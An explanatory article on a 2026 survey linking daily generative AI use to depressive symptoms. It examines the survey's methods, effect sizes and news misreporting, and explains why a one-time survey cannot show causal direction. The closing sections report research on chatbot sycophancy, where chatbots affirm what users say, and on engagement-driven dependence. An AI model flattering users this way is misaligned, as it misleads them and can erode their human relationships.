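# Does chatbot use cause depression, or does depression lead to chatbot use? The January 2026 Mass General Brigham survey

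## What the survey asked and what it found

Generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that writes text, answers questions or makes pictures on request, reached a mass public when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2025, newspapers were carrying accounts of people whose delusions had deepened in conversation with a chatbot and, in rare cases, of suicide attempts. Few researchers, however, had studied whether ordinary users were in better or worse spirits than people who didn't use AI. On 21 January 2026, the journal JAMA Network Open published a large survey on the subject, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, led by Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, part of the Mass General Brigham hospital group. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) reported that adults who used AI at least once a day had somewhat more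 symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability than other adults.

The finding could mean that AI use lowers people's mood (the harm explanation). It could also mean that people whose mood is already low use AI more, which epidemiologists call reverse causation, or that a third factor causes both. The strength of this evidence depends on who answered, which questions they saw and how large the difference was. Much of the news coverage got at least one of these details wrong.

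### Who answered

The data come from the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), a series of surveys across all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., which began as the COVID States Project. In its 35th wave, between 20 April and 27 May 2025, 20,847 adults filled in an online questionnaire. Their average age was 47, and just under half were women.

The participants came from PureSpectrum, a company that pools commercial survey panels, which are standing lists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. The sample was therefore not drawn at random from the population. To make it more representative of the country, the researchers set quotas in every state for age, gender, and race and ethnicity. They then weighted the answers, counting people from groups that were underrepresented relative to census figures somewhat more and people from overrepresented groups somewhat less.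 The weights used the same three traits plus education, region and whether someone lives in a city, suburb or rural area, so they don't correct for other ways in which people who join panels may be unusual.

Each person answered once, and the questions about AI and about mood sat in the same questionnaire. Researchers call this a cross-sectional design.

### The questions

Every respondent saw the question "How often do you use the following technologies or products?", with "Artificial intelligence (AI)" among the items. More than half said they had never used AI.

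| Answer | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11,338 | 54.4% |
| Once or twice | 2,891 | 13.9% |
| About once a month | 1,227 | 5.9% |
| About once a week | 1,407 | 6.7% |
| Multiple times a week | 1,832 | 8.8% |
| Every day | 1,053 | 5.1% |
| Multiple times a day | 1,099 | 5.3% |

The last two rows together include 2,152 people, or 10.3% of the sample, who are the "daily users" in the headlines. Some respondents might have known the technology by another name, so the researchers also asked the question using terms such as "generative AI" and "large language models" (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and got nearly identical results.

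Respondents also reported whether they used AI for personal purposes, work or school, and could choose more than one. Among daily users, 87.1% chose personal use, 48.0% work and 11.4% school. The article reports nothing else about what people did with AI, such as which products they used, how long their sessions lasted or what topics they covered.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a widely used medical questionnaire. It asks how often each of nine symptoms, including poor sleep, trouble concentrating and thoughts of being better off dead, has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each symptom scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms, the level at which a doctor would usually refer someone for treatment. The PHQ-9 screens for depression but doesn't diagnose it.

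Two shorter scales covered anxiety and irritability. The GAD-2 has two questions about anxiety, with totals from 0 to 6, and a total of 3 or more suggests a probable anxiety disorder. The BITe-5 has five items on how often the person felt or acted irritable in the past two weeks, with totals from 5 to 30. Its designers tried to keep it from simply measuring depression again.

### How large the differences were

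Before any statistical modelling, the daily users scored a little worse on every scale.

| Measure | At least daily (2,152 people) | Less than daily (18,695 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 32.0% | 25.9% |
| Average GAD-2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Average BITe-5 | 13.7 | 12.8 |

These raw figures compare two rather different groups. Men made up 61.5% of the daily users and 48.5% of the rest. Over a third of the daily users had household incomes of $100,000 or more, against 18.3% of the others, and they were twice as likely to hold a graduate degree. They were also younger and more urban. All of these traits can be associated with depression regardless of chatbot use, so a fair comparison has to account for them.

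Perlis and colleagues used linear regression, which fits one equation to everyone's scores at once. The equation is roughly PHQ-9 score = a starting value + an amount for how often the person uses AI + amounts for age group, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and type of place. The amount for each answer is called its regression coefficient. Including the demographic terms is called adjustment. With them included, the coefficient for AI use is the average difference in PHQ-9 score between people who match on those traits but use AI at different frequencies. The regression cannot adjust for traits that the equation leaves out.

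After adjustment, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.55 to 1.62. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it (0.35 to 1.37), so the estimated difference was no larger for the heaviest users than for daily users.

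A person's PHQ-9 score rises by one point when a single symptom goes from "not at all" to the next step up. The standard deviation (SD), which measures the spread of scores, was 6.7 points in this sample. The difference of 1.08 points for daily use is therefore about 0.16 SD, and the difference of 0.86 points for use several times a day is about 0.13 SD. Both are below 0.2 SD, which is a small effect by a common rule of thumb in psychology from the statistician Jacob Cohen. If scores followed a bell curve (PHQ-9 scores do so only loosely, since many people score near zero), a randomly chosen daily user would score higher than an otherwise similar non-user about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if daily use made no difference to scores.

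Outside experts thought the effect was small when the article came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use and depressive symptoms*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson of Stetson University called most of the effects "near zero" and too trivial to worry about. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, thought that better measurement of AI use might shrink "a very small effect to zero". Ferguson is right that the effect is small for any one person. But the confidence intervals exclude zero, and a small shift in the average can still move a fair number of people across a threshold.

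The best-known figure is based on how many people crossed that threshold. Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of at least moderate symptoms were 29% higher among daily users, an odds ratio of 1.29 (1.15 to 1.46), which they round to 30% in the article's summary. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% scored 10 or more, so the odds were 0.259 / 0.741, or 0.35. Among daily users they were 0.320 / 0.680, or 0.47. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.35, and adjusting for the demographic traits lowers it to 1.29.

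The comparison group for this odds ratio is almost certainly everyone who used AI less than daily, including people who used it several times a week and the 61% of the group who never used it. The article doesn't explicitly identify the comparison group, but its methods section describes splitting the sample into at least daily and less than daily use, and it gives a single odds ratio for all daily users. The regression coefficients, however, compare each level of use with people who never used AI.

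Starting from 25.9%, an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to about 31% of daily users having symptoms, or roughly five more people in every hundred. That makes daily users about 20% more likely to have symptoms, not 29%. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of about three to eight more people in every hundred.

### Age, anxiety and irritability

The link between AI use and depressive symptoms varied with age but not with gender. It was clear among people aged 25 to 44, with a coefficient of 1.22 points (0.70 to 1.74) and an odds ratio of 1.32 (1.13 to 1.54), and among those aged 45 to 64, with a coefficient of 1.38 points (0.72 to 2.05) and an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.24 to 1.92). Perlis and colleagues found no statistically significant link among people aged 18 to 24 or 65 and over. However, those two groups included only 214 and 155 daily users, so the survey could easily have missed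 a one-point difference.

The summary box at the top of the article reports a stronger link "particularly among younger users", which the age results do not support. News agencies repeated the claim. A story from the Turkish agency Anadolu, published in Malay Mail (2026), said that younger users "appeared particularly vulnerable". Harvard Kennedy School, where one of the co-authors teaches, mistook the coefficients for levels of depression and wrote in its summary that symptoms were highest among people between 25 and 44. The coefficients compare users with non-users of the same age, so a large one does not mean that the age group has the most symptoms.

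Chatbot use had adjusted links to anxiety and irritability similar to its link to depression, according to the article, and the coefficients are in a supplement. In the raw averages, which roughly indicate the size of these links, daily users scored 0.2 points higher on the GAD-2 anxiety scale (about 0.1 SD) and 0.9 points higher on the BITe-5 irritability scale (about 0.15 SD).

The researchers also checked whether AI use was a proxy for time on social media, which earlier studies had tied to low mood. In these answers, it was not. Frequent AI users used social media no more often than other respondents, and adjusting for social media use left the coefficients for AI use about the same.

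When the regression included all three purposes of use, only personal use had a statistically significant link to PHQ-9 scores. It was associated with scores 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52), about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

### How "personal use" became "emotional support"

That third of a point got a lot of attention in the press. The survey did not ask about emotional support. "Personal use" covered everything outside work and school, from asking for a soup recipe to talking through a divorce. Assuming that people who never used AI ticked nothing, about 83% of less frequent users chose personal use, close to the 87% of daily users who did. The larger difference was in work use, which 48% of daily users ticked, compared with about 26% of less frequent users.

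David Harley of the British Psychological Society, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, found the three categories "not very informative", because they don't separate requests for emotional advice from requests for help with writing style. In *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, a commentary in a medical AI journal, Lee (2026) thinks the category probably mixes casual curiosity, entertainment, advice and the search for comfort, which may relate to mood in quite different ways.

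News reports added their own details about what personal use meant. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* said that the personal reasons of the 87% included recommendations, advice, help with decisions and "emotional support". MediaOne's *Study Raises Concerns Over Using AI Chatbots For Emotional Support* (2026), which appeared five days after the study, presented emotional support as the study's subject. Geo News' *Using AI for emotional advice causes depression, anxiety* was the furthest from the evidence, because its headline presented a possible use as the main one and a correlation as a cause. Geo News also gave the 87.1% as a share of all participants, but it is a share of the daily users and represents 1,875 people, or 9% of the sample. The lists in MyChesCo and Geo News are so alike that they probably have a common source, but neither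 outlet names one, and the list is not in the journal article.

Some coverage also replaced "AI" with chatbots. Malay Mail wrote of Americans who "chat with" AI every day. The Star's *Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression* (2026), the headline on a story from the German agency dpa, described frequent use as dependency, which no survey question had measured. The survey question was about AI, so a person who generated pictures every day would count as a daily user. The substitution is understandable, though, because most exposure to AI probably does come through chatbots, as Geo News reports Perlis saying.

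Respondents could tick every purpose for using AI that applied to them, and the survey did not ask which was their main one. HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*, written for clinicians, gave the coefficients with the right comparison group and warned that the data cannot establish causality, but it placed the strongest link among people who used AI "primarily" for personal purposes. KTVU's *AI use linked to higher rates of depressive symptoms* made the same mistake. The dpa story went further and compared frequent personal users with people who use AI only at the office, a comparison that does not appear in the survey article.

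Some outlets also misreported odds ratios as differences in likelihood. South First (2026) wrote "29 percent more likely", and Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression* wrote "50% more likely" for ages 45 to 64. Outlets also gave different comparison groups. Malay Mail named occasional users, while Snaith (2026), in *Why do some daily AI users have higher rates of depression?*, a Medical News Today newsletter, named people who never use AI.

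### What the researchers said about direction

Several reports added that people with symptoms may turn to AI for comfort or validation, and readers could easily mistake this for a finding of the study. Both ideas appeared in a story by the news agency HealthDay, which WINK News carried. The story paraphrased the researchers as saying that their design makes it hard to tell whether AI fosters depression or depressed people go to AI for comfort. In the same story, Sunny Tang, a psychiatrist at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research in New York who had no part in the study, suggested that people with symptoms might use AI to get help, cope with loneliness or find validation. Perlis, quoted in Snaith's newsletter, doesn't suggest a motive and raises only the possibility that people with more symptoms of depression "use AI more often".

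The questionnaire did not ask people why they used AI beyond the three boxes, so none of this rests on survey data. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit the idea that personal AI use causes depressive symptoms, but are "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use, or with neither". They add that they could not rule out the influence of unmeasured factors, such as psychiatric diagnoses that predate the AI use. Ellis listed the same three possibilities, judged them equally plausible, and suggested social isolation as a possible unmeasured third factor.

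## Why a single survey cannot show which came first

Perlis and colleagues left the direction of the link open because several different chains of events would have produced the same answers from the 20,847 people surveyed.

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause of a disease as something that preceded it and without which the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred later. The harm explanation therefore compares a daily user's mood in May 2025 with the mood the same person would have had that month without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers have to compare users with other people instead. That comparison is fair only if the two groups would have had the same rate of symptoms had neither used AI, a condition epidemiologists call exchangeability.

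Reverse causation breaks this condition because the outcome changes the exposure (the suspected cause). *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a research guide for kidney transplant doctors, gives the example of a survey that asks patients about lung cancer and their current smoking. Smoking could look protective because some people smoke less once they have cancer.

Confounding, where something else influences both the exposure and the outcome, also breaks the condition. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, use a deliberately simplified example in which overcrowding leads people to drink and also gives them tuberculosis. Drinkers would then have more tuberculosis than other people even if alcohol had no effect on it. Finally, the influence can run both ways, with low mood leading to more AI use, which in turn changes mood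 for worse or for better.

### One table, several histories

The survey's own counts show how little the link reveals about its origin.

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least daily AI use | 688 | 1,464 | 2,152 |
| Less than daily | 4,797 | 13,898 | 18,695 |
| Total | 5,485 | 15,362 | 20,847 |

The table counts the few people without a PHQ-9 score among "all others", so its counts give 25.7% for the less frequent users, while the article reports 25.9%. This difference does not affect the argument.

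Suppose AI use harms mood and mood has no influence on AI use. Then the 2,152 daily users took up daily use for reasons unrelated to how they felt. Without it, 25.7% of them (552 people) would have had at least moderate symptoms, the same share as among everyone else. Daily use raised the share to 32.0% (688 people), so in this case about 136 people in the sample have symptoms because of AI.

Suppose instead that AI use has no effect on mood. 5,485 people have symptoms for unrelated reasons, and feeling low makes people a little more likely to use AI. Of those with symptoms, 12.54% use it daily, compared with 9.53% of the rest. That gives 688 daily users with symptoms and 1,464 without, so the table is exactly the same.

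Confounding can also produce the association between AI use and depressive symptoms. If 20% of people had a trait the survey didn't measure, such as social isolation, and it raised the chance of both symptoms and daily AI use, symptoms would be more common among daily users even if neither affected the other.

| | People | Daily AI users | Chance of symptoms, whatever their AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
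| With the trait | 4,169 | 734 (17.6%) | 58.3% |
| Without the trait | 16,678 | 1,418 (8.5%) | 18.3% |

Daily users are no more depressed than less frequent users, whether we compare people with the trait or people without it. But 34% of daily users have the trait, against 18% of less frequent users, so daily users as a group have more symptoms. In total, 687 daily users and 4,796 less frequent users have symptoms, each one person short of the real count because the percentages are rounded. This imaginary trait has a strong effect on symptoms, and the table doesn't show whether anything like it exists.

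These histories predict different results if AI use or symptoms changed. If all the daily users cut back, the harm explanation predicts about 136 fewer people with symptoms, while reverse causation and confounding predict no improvement. If a treatment relieved everyone's symptoms, reverse causation predicts about 165 fewer daily users, while the harm explanation predicts no change in AI use. *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, is still a standard reference on how to get from a correlation to a cause. Hill, known for his work on smoking and lung cancer, considered the decisive question in preventive medicine to be whether changing the suspected cause would change how often people fall ill. A survey that changes nothing and questions each person only once cannot answer that.

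One might hope that the odds ratio at least points in one direction, since news reports present it as the effect of AI use on depression. It doesn't. With symptoms as the outcome, these counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.36, a shade above the 1.35 from the article's percentages, which leave out the missing scores. Now make AI use the outcome. Among people with symptoms the odds of daily use are 688 / 4,797, or 0.143, and among the rest they are 1,464 / 13,898, or 0.105. The ratio is again 1.36. Both calculations reduce to the same expression:

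(688 × 13,898) / (1,464 × 4,797) = 1.36

An odds ratio is the same whichever of the two conditions is treated as the outcome. Bland (2006), a set of teaching notes on medical statistics, gives the example of childhood bronchitis and later cough, where the odds ratio is 2.397 in both directions. Headlines reported only that daily chatbot users have 36% higher odds of depressive symptoms, but the same finding means that people with depressive symptoms have 36% higher odds of daily use.

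Daily users are 1.25 times as likely as others to have symptoms, and people with symptoms are 1.32 times as likely as others to be daily users. These ratios of percentages differ only because symptoms are more common than daily use in this sample, so the difference does not show which came first.

### When each affects the other

In each history so far, either chatbot use affects depression or depression affects chatbot use. In real life both probably happen, and two-way influence makes the regression coefficient harder to interpret than it looks.

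Let *x* be how much a person uses AI and *y* how many symptoms they have, both measured from the average. Two equations describe the loop:

*y* = *a*·*x* + *u*

*x* = *b*·*y* + *v*

Here *a* is the effect of AI use on symptoms, which is what everyone wants to know, and *b* is the effect of symptoms on AI use. Everything else that affects mood goes into *u*, and everything else that affects AI use goes into *v*. Assume that *u* and *v* are independent of each other, so that there is no confounding at all. Substituting one equation into the other gives

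*x* = (*v* + *b*·*u*) / (1 − *a*·*b*)

*y* = (*u* + *a*·*v*) / (1 − *a*·*b*)

as long as *a*·*b* is below 1 (otherwise each round of the loop would be at least as large as the last, and it would never settle). The first line contains the problem. A regression of symptoms on AI use assumes that AI use is unrelated to the other influences on mood, but *x* includes a share of *u* whenever *b* isn't zero. A bereavement, for example, lowers someone's mood, and the low mood raises their AI use.

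The slope that the regression reports is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. The factor 1 − *a*·*b* cancels, which leaves

slope = (*a*·var(*v*) + *b*·var(*u*)) / (var(*v*) + *b*²·var(*u*))

If *b* is zero, the slope equals *a* and the regression is right. If *a* is zero and *b* is positive, the slope is still positive. With var(*u*) and var(*v*) both set to 1, very different combinations of effects give nearly the same result:

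| Effect of AI use on symptoms (*a*) | Effect of symptoms on AI use (*b*) | Slope in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.096 |

In the last two rows, the regression slope is a poor guide to the effect of AI use. When *a* is −0.10, AI use relieves symptoms, but users still look more depressed than non-users, much as people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't. When *a* is 0.30, AI use does three times as much harm as the slope indicates. The slope is small because depressed people in this case use AI less, which is plausible because loss of interest is a symptom of depression. A weak link in a one-time survey is therefore compatible with a benefit, no effect, or a harm well above the published coefficient.

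The slope cannot show which came first, however it is analyzed, because the model has more unknowns than a single survey can determine. The survey yields three quantities: how widely AI use varies, how widely symptoms vary, and how closely they go together. The equations contain four unknowns, which are *a*, *b* and the variances of *u* and *v*. Almost any value of *a*, including zero, can match the data exactly with suitable values for the other three. Confounding, which here means a correlation between *u* and *v*, adds a fifth unknown.

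### Why more people and more adjustment do not settle it

A larger sample would measure those three quantities more precisely, but it would not add a fourth. If Perlis and colleagues had surveyed four times as many people, the confidence interval around their coefficient for daily use would have been about half as wide. If they had surveyed every adult in the country, they would know the exact size of the link, and every history above would still fit it. Statistical significance does not show which came first either, because it concerns whether chance could have produced the link. Hill said that significance tests guard against chance and indicate the likely size of its effects, but that beyond this they "contribute nothing to the 'proof' of our hypothesis".

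Adjusting for demographic traits removes confounding by those traits, but it cannot remove reverse causation, which can operate within every demographic group. For example, if daily users had more symptoms than non-users among suburban women aged 45 to 64 with a college degree and a household income between $50,000 and $100,000, all the same explanations would still be possible.

Adjusting for more variables, such as loneliness, sleep, health and employment, would not solve the problem, because the right way to treat each one depends on when it changed. If loneliness makes people both depressed and keen on chatbots, it is a confounder and should be adjusted for. If heavy chatbot use makes people lonely and the loneliness depresses them, it is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide part of the harm. Researchers cannot tell these two cases apart using a questionnaire that measures loneliness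 on the same day as everything else.

Adjusting for a collider, a variable that two others both influence, can create a false link between those two. *Cross‐Sectional Studies* (Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on surveys of this kind, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Early research, much of it limited to hospital patients, suggested that smoking might protect against infection. Smoking-related disease and COVID-19 both put people in hospital, so patients admitted for one were less likely than the rest to have the other. Smokers in hospital therefore seemed to have less COVID-19, even if smoking gave no protection.

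Among the traits that the January survey's model adjusts for, age is safe to include because neither depression nor chatbot use can change it. Income is less clear, because years of depression can lower a person's earnings. This probably doesn't seriously distort the published coefficient, but it shows why adjusting for more variables isn't always safe. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that reliable adjustment usually requires measuring the confounders before the exposure and the exposure before the outcome.

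### What the questions reveal about timing

Hill listed nine features of a correlation to consider before calling it causal. The fourth was temporality, or "which is the cart and which the horse?" For example, he asked whether a particular diet leads to a disease or the early stages of the disease lead to the odd diet. Hill said that none of the nine was indispensable, though textbooks often present temporality as his requirement that a cause precede its effect. But Rothman and Greenland, who find exceptions to nearly everything else on the list, later called this criterion "inarguable", and Shimonovich and colleagues also treat it as fundamental.

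The January questionnaire didn't record when a person's depression or AI use began. For someone who answered on 20 May 2025, the PHQ-9 covered the two weeks since about 6 May, but the score doesn't show whether the symptoms began that month or ten years earlier. The AI question was worded "How often do you use" and gave no dates, so "every day" is the right answer both for a person who has used ChatGPT since 2023 and for one who started the weekend before. *Real-world evidence for primary care*, a 2025 primer for medical researchers, describes the same problem in patient records, where a single entry with a patient's weight and an antidepressant prescription doesn't show whether the weight gain or the drug came first.

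ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the average respondent was 47, so many of those who have ever been depressed must have had their first episode before they could have used it. Chatbots didn't cause those episodes. But as Rothman and Greenland point out, cases in which the supposed cause came second show only that it was not the cause in those cases. AI use could still have set off a first episode in other people or a relapse in the same people.

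A start date for AI use would not be enough to show which came first either. Symptoms build up gradually, and a person might begin asking a chatbot about bad sleep some weeks before their PHQ-9 score reaches 10. The AI use would then appear to come first, even though early symptoms had prompted it. Shimonovich and colleagues describe this problem with alcohol and tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may begin well before it is diagnosed, and the social exclusion it causes may lead to drinking in the meantime. They propose measuring the illness earlier as well, which takes more than one survey.

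A further ambiguity comes from counting people who are depressed now and not people who have just become depressed. The number of current cases depends both on how often depression starts and on how long it lasts. Reichenheim and Coutinho (2010), in *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies*, set out the relation for a population in a steady state:

odds of having the condition = rate of new cases × average duration

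An odds ratio of 1.36 could therefore mean that daily users become depressed 36% more often. It could also mean that they become depressed as often as other people but take 36% longer to recover, say about eight months instead of six. A chatbot that only prolonged depression would still be harmful, though the remedy might be different. But longer episodes also give people more time to discover chatbots, and in that case depression would be leading to chatbot use.

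Reichenheim and Coutinho name five requirements that a one-time survey must meet to support a causal conclusion. The population must be stable, including the sizes of the exposed and unexposed groups. People must not drop out of it at different rates depending on exposure. The illness must last equally long in both groups, it must not influence the exposure, and there must be good grounds for placing the exposure first. AI use was growing fast in spring 2025, so the first requirement is not met. The last two are in dispute here, since the question is whether depression leads to chatbot use and which of them came first.

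### What a one-time survey can establish

The survey is still useful for description, which is what Baumeister and colleagues recommend this design for. It measured how large the link is, which matters because public claims range from "near zero" to an epidemic. It also found that the link is clearest among people aged 25 to 64, a pattern that any explanation now has to fit.

A single survey can also test rival explanations if it measures them. If AI use were linked to depression only because frequent AI users spend a lot of time online, adjusting for social media use should have shrunk the coefficient for AI use, but it didn't. The test was fairly crude, since it used only how often each person used their most-used platform and not how many hours they spent, but it could have shown a smaller coefficient.

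And the counts rule out some strong claims. Daily AI use does not go with depression in most people, because 68% of daily users did not score 10 or more. Nor can daily use be the main source of depressive symptoms among US adults if the harm explanation is taken at face value. About 87% of the respondents with at least moderate symptoms used AI less than daily or not at all. Even if the whole raw difference were harm, the 136 extra cases would be 2.5% of the 5,485. (This ignores any effect of less frequent use, and the true share could be higher if something masks part of the harm, as in the last row of the table of slopes.)

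The survey describes differences between people, but the harm explanation is about changes within a person. *Description, prediction and causation*, a methods paper on research with children and adolescents, notes that data collected at a single point in time cannot separate lasting differences between individuals from temporary ups and downs. Daily users might always have been slightly gloomier than average, or they might have been having a bad month when they were surveyed.

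### When one-time data do show direction

There are exceptions to the rule that one-time data cannot reveal direction, and each depends on an assumption from outside the data.

The simplest exception is an exposure that was settled long before the outcome, such as the inherited gene variants and parents' education that Baumeister and colleagues mention. Depression at 40 cannot change a person's genes, so reverse causation is impossible. Confounding is still possible, because parents' education is related to many other aspects of a childhood. In the January survey, the exception applies to age, since using AI cannot change how old someone is. It doesn't apply to AI use, which a person can start or stop at any time.

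Researchers can also ask people when they started using AI daily and when they first felt depressed. The answers depend on accurate memories, and people who feel low may remember their earlier moods as worse than they were. Perlis and colleagues do not report asking these questions.

Another method uses an instrumental variable, something that changes the exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of using cigarette prices to study the effect of smoking on tooth loss. Higher prices make people smoke less, and losing teeth does not change the price of cigarettes, so the instrument avoids reverse causation. The method relies on two assumptions that researchers cannot fully verify from the data. Prices must affect tooth loss only through smoking (the exclusion restriction), and no third factor can influence both prices and tooth loss (exchangeability,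 now applied to the instrument).

A chatbot study could compare firms that gave all their staff an AI subscription with similar firms that did not. Suppose daily use were 20 percentage points higher in the firms with subscriptions, and the share of staff with symptoms were 1 point higher. If the subscriptions affected mood only through daily use, the extra daily users would account for the whole difference, so the effect would be 1 / 20, or five more cases per hundred extra daily users. But if the subscriptions also made staff fear for their jobs, the exclusion restriction would fail. If richer firms bought more subscriptions and also had happier staff, exchangeability would fail. The January survey has no variable nearly as suitable as these subscriptions. Income, education and living in a city all predict AI use, but each can affect mood in many other ways.

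The last exception requires no outside event, only data that don't follow a bell curve. If *x* is the roll of one die and *y* is the sum of that die and a second one, then *x* is a cause of *y*. When *y* is predicted from *x*, the error comes from the second die, which varies equally widely whatever *x* is. When *x* is predicted from *y*, the best straight-line guess is half of *y*. If *y* is 2, both dice show 1 and the guess is exactly right. If *y* is 7, the guess can be wrong by as much as 2.5 in either direction. The size of the errors depends on *y*, which shows that this prediction runs from effect to cause. If *x* and the other influence on *y* both followed a bell curve, the errors would look the same whichever variable was predicted, and they couldn't show which was the cause. Statisticians have built a family of methods on this asymmetry, and the best known is LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian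 acyclic model).

PHQ-9 scores are far from a bell curve, which suits this approach, but its basic form also assumes straight-line effects, no hidden common cause and no feedback. A hidden common cause and feedback are among the explanations it would need to distinguish. The scales cause problems too, because the survey records AI use in seven uneven steps from "never" to "multiple times a day", and PHQ-9 scores can't fall below zero. Because of that floor, groups with higher averages also tend to have more widely spread scores. The standard deviation was 7.2 points among daily users and 6.7 among the others. If AI use simply added a fixed amount to everyone's score, the two would be about equal. An algorithm that uses patterns in the errors to infer causal direction could easily mistake this effect of the questionnaire for evidence of that direction.

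## The case that AI use worsens mood

The January survey cannot show whether AI use or low mood came first, so the harm explanation needs other support. Its defenders have to explain plausibly how AI use could lower mood, and find details in the data that are more likely if AI use worsens mood than if low mood leads people to use AI.

Few of them think that all AI use is harmful. Perlis told NBC News, in a story available as 1001rss' *Using AI for advice or other personal reasons linked to depression*, that he worries mainly about general-purpose chatbots, which are "really not designed to take up people's social support". Researchers at Stanford University have a similar concern about AI companions, chatbots with a persona that many users treat as a friend or partner. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article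 from the university's AI institute, the researcher Yutong Zhang calls such company a "social snack", which relieves loneliness briefly but lacks what lasting well-being requires. The article warns of a vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to a companion, see even less of other people, become lonelier and turn to the companion more. In this circle, loneliness and companion use each increase the other (*a* and *b* are both positive in the equations above), so evidence that lonely or depressed people seek out chatbots would not refute it.

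### Less contact with people

Psychologists have long suspected that digital media displace healthier activities, such as seeing friends or playing sport. Harley raised this idea in the Science Media Centre's reactions to the January survey. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to people who use AI for practical tasks and never think of it as company.

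Without AI, someone who wants a recipe or an idea for a work project might ask a relative or a colleague, and get a little company along with the answer. A chatbot is available at any hour, and using it avoids the awkwardness of asking a favor, so they ask it instead. Each lost exchange is trivial, but Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even minimal contact with other people improved mood and the sense of belonging. If enough of these exchanges disappear, the person becomes lonelier, and loneliness can damage mental health.

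The main advantage of this version of the harm explanation is that it could apply to ordinary users. If AI lowered mood only through intimate conversation, it could hardly affect most of them. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, while practical guidance, information and writing made up 77%.

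This argument has two weaknesses. First, AI also saves time, which people might spend with friends, so its net effect could be more contact or less. Second, being lonely is not the same as being depressed. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, the users became slightly less lonely, but their emotional state did not measurably improve.

### Dependence

Chatbot use could also worsen mood by becoming a habit. Someone who feels anxious or stuck opens a chatbot and feels better, so the next time they open it sooner. They get less practice at working through a problem alone or phoning a friend, and after a while being without the chatbot is distressing. Commercial design may speed this up. Dora Zhao, who worked with Zhang on the companion research, told Stanford HAI that the products "are designed to promote engagement".

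Perlis and colleagues begin their paper on the January survey by citing a study of more than three million chatbot conversations. In that study, some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and socialized less, while briefer use was associated with better well-being. In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* presented OpenAI's findings on heavy use and loneliness as a warning that AI companies might repeat the mistakes of social networks.

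In Zhang and Zhao's survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion service, people who used the service more intensely had better well-being overall. But the link was negative among people with small social networks, especially those who came mainly for companionship. Users who disclosed more sensitive information also had lower well-being, although confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. These findings are correlations, and the disclosure result could arise because people in crisis have more to disclose.

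### Agreeable answers

Chatbots tend to affirm what users tell them, which researchers call sycophancy. A depressed person might write that their friends are tired of them. A friend would probably object, but a sycophantic chatbot might agree, giving the person another reason to stay at home.

There is little direct evidence for this route to depression. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite experiments in which a single sycophantic conversation made people more extreme in their political views or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Neither effect is the same as hopelessness or self-blame. In their own test with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person in a conflict more after a sycophantic conversation about it than after a neutral one.

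Ibrahim and colleagues have better evidence for a different effect, on how people experience human company. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

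In a longer experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers attribute part of the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction to this narrower gap.

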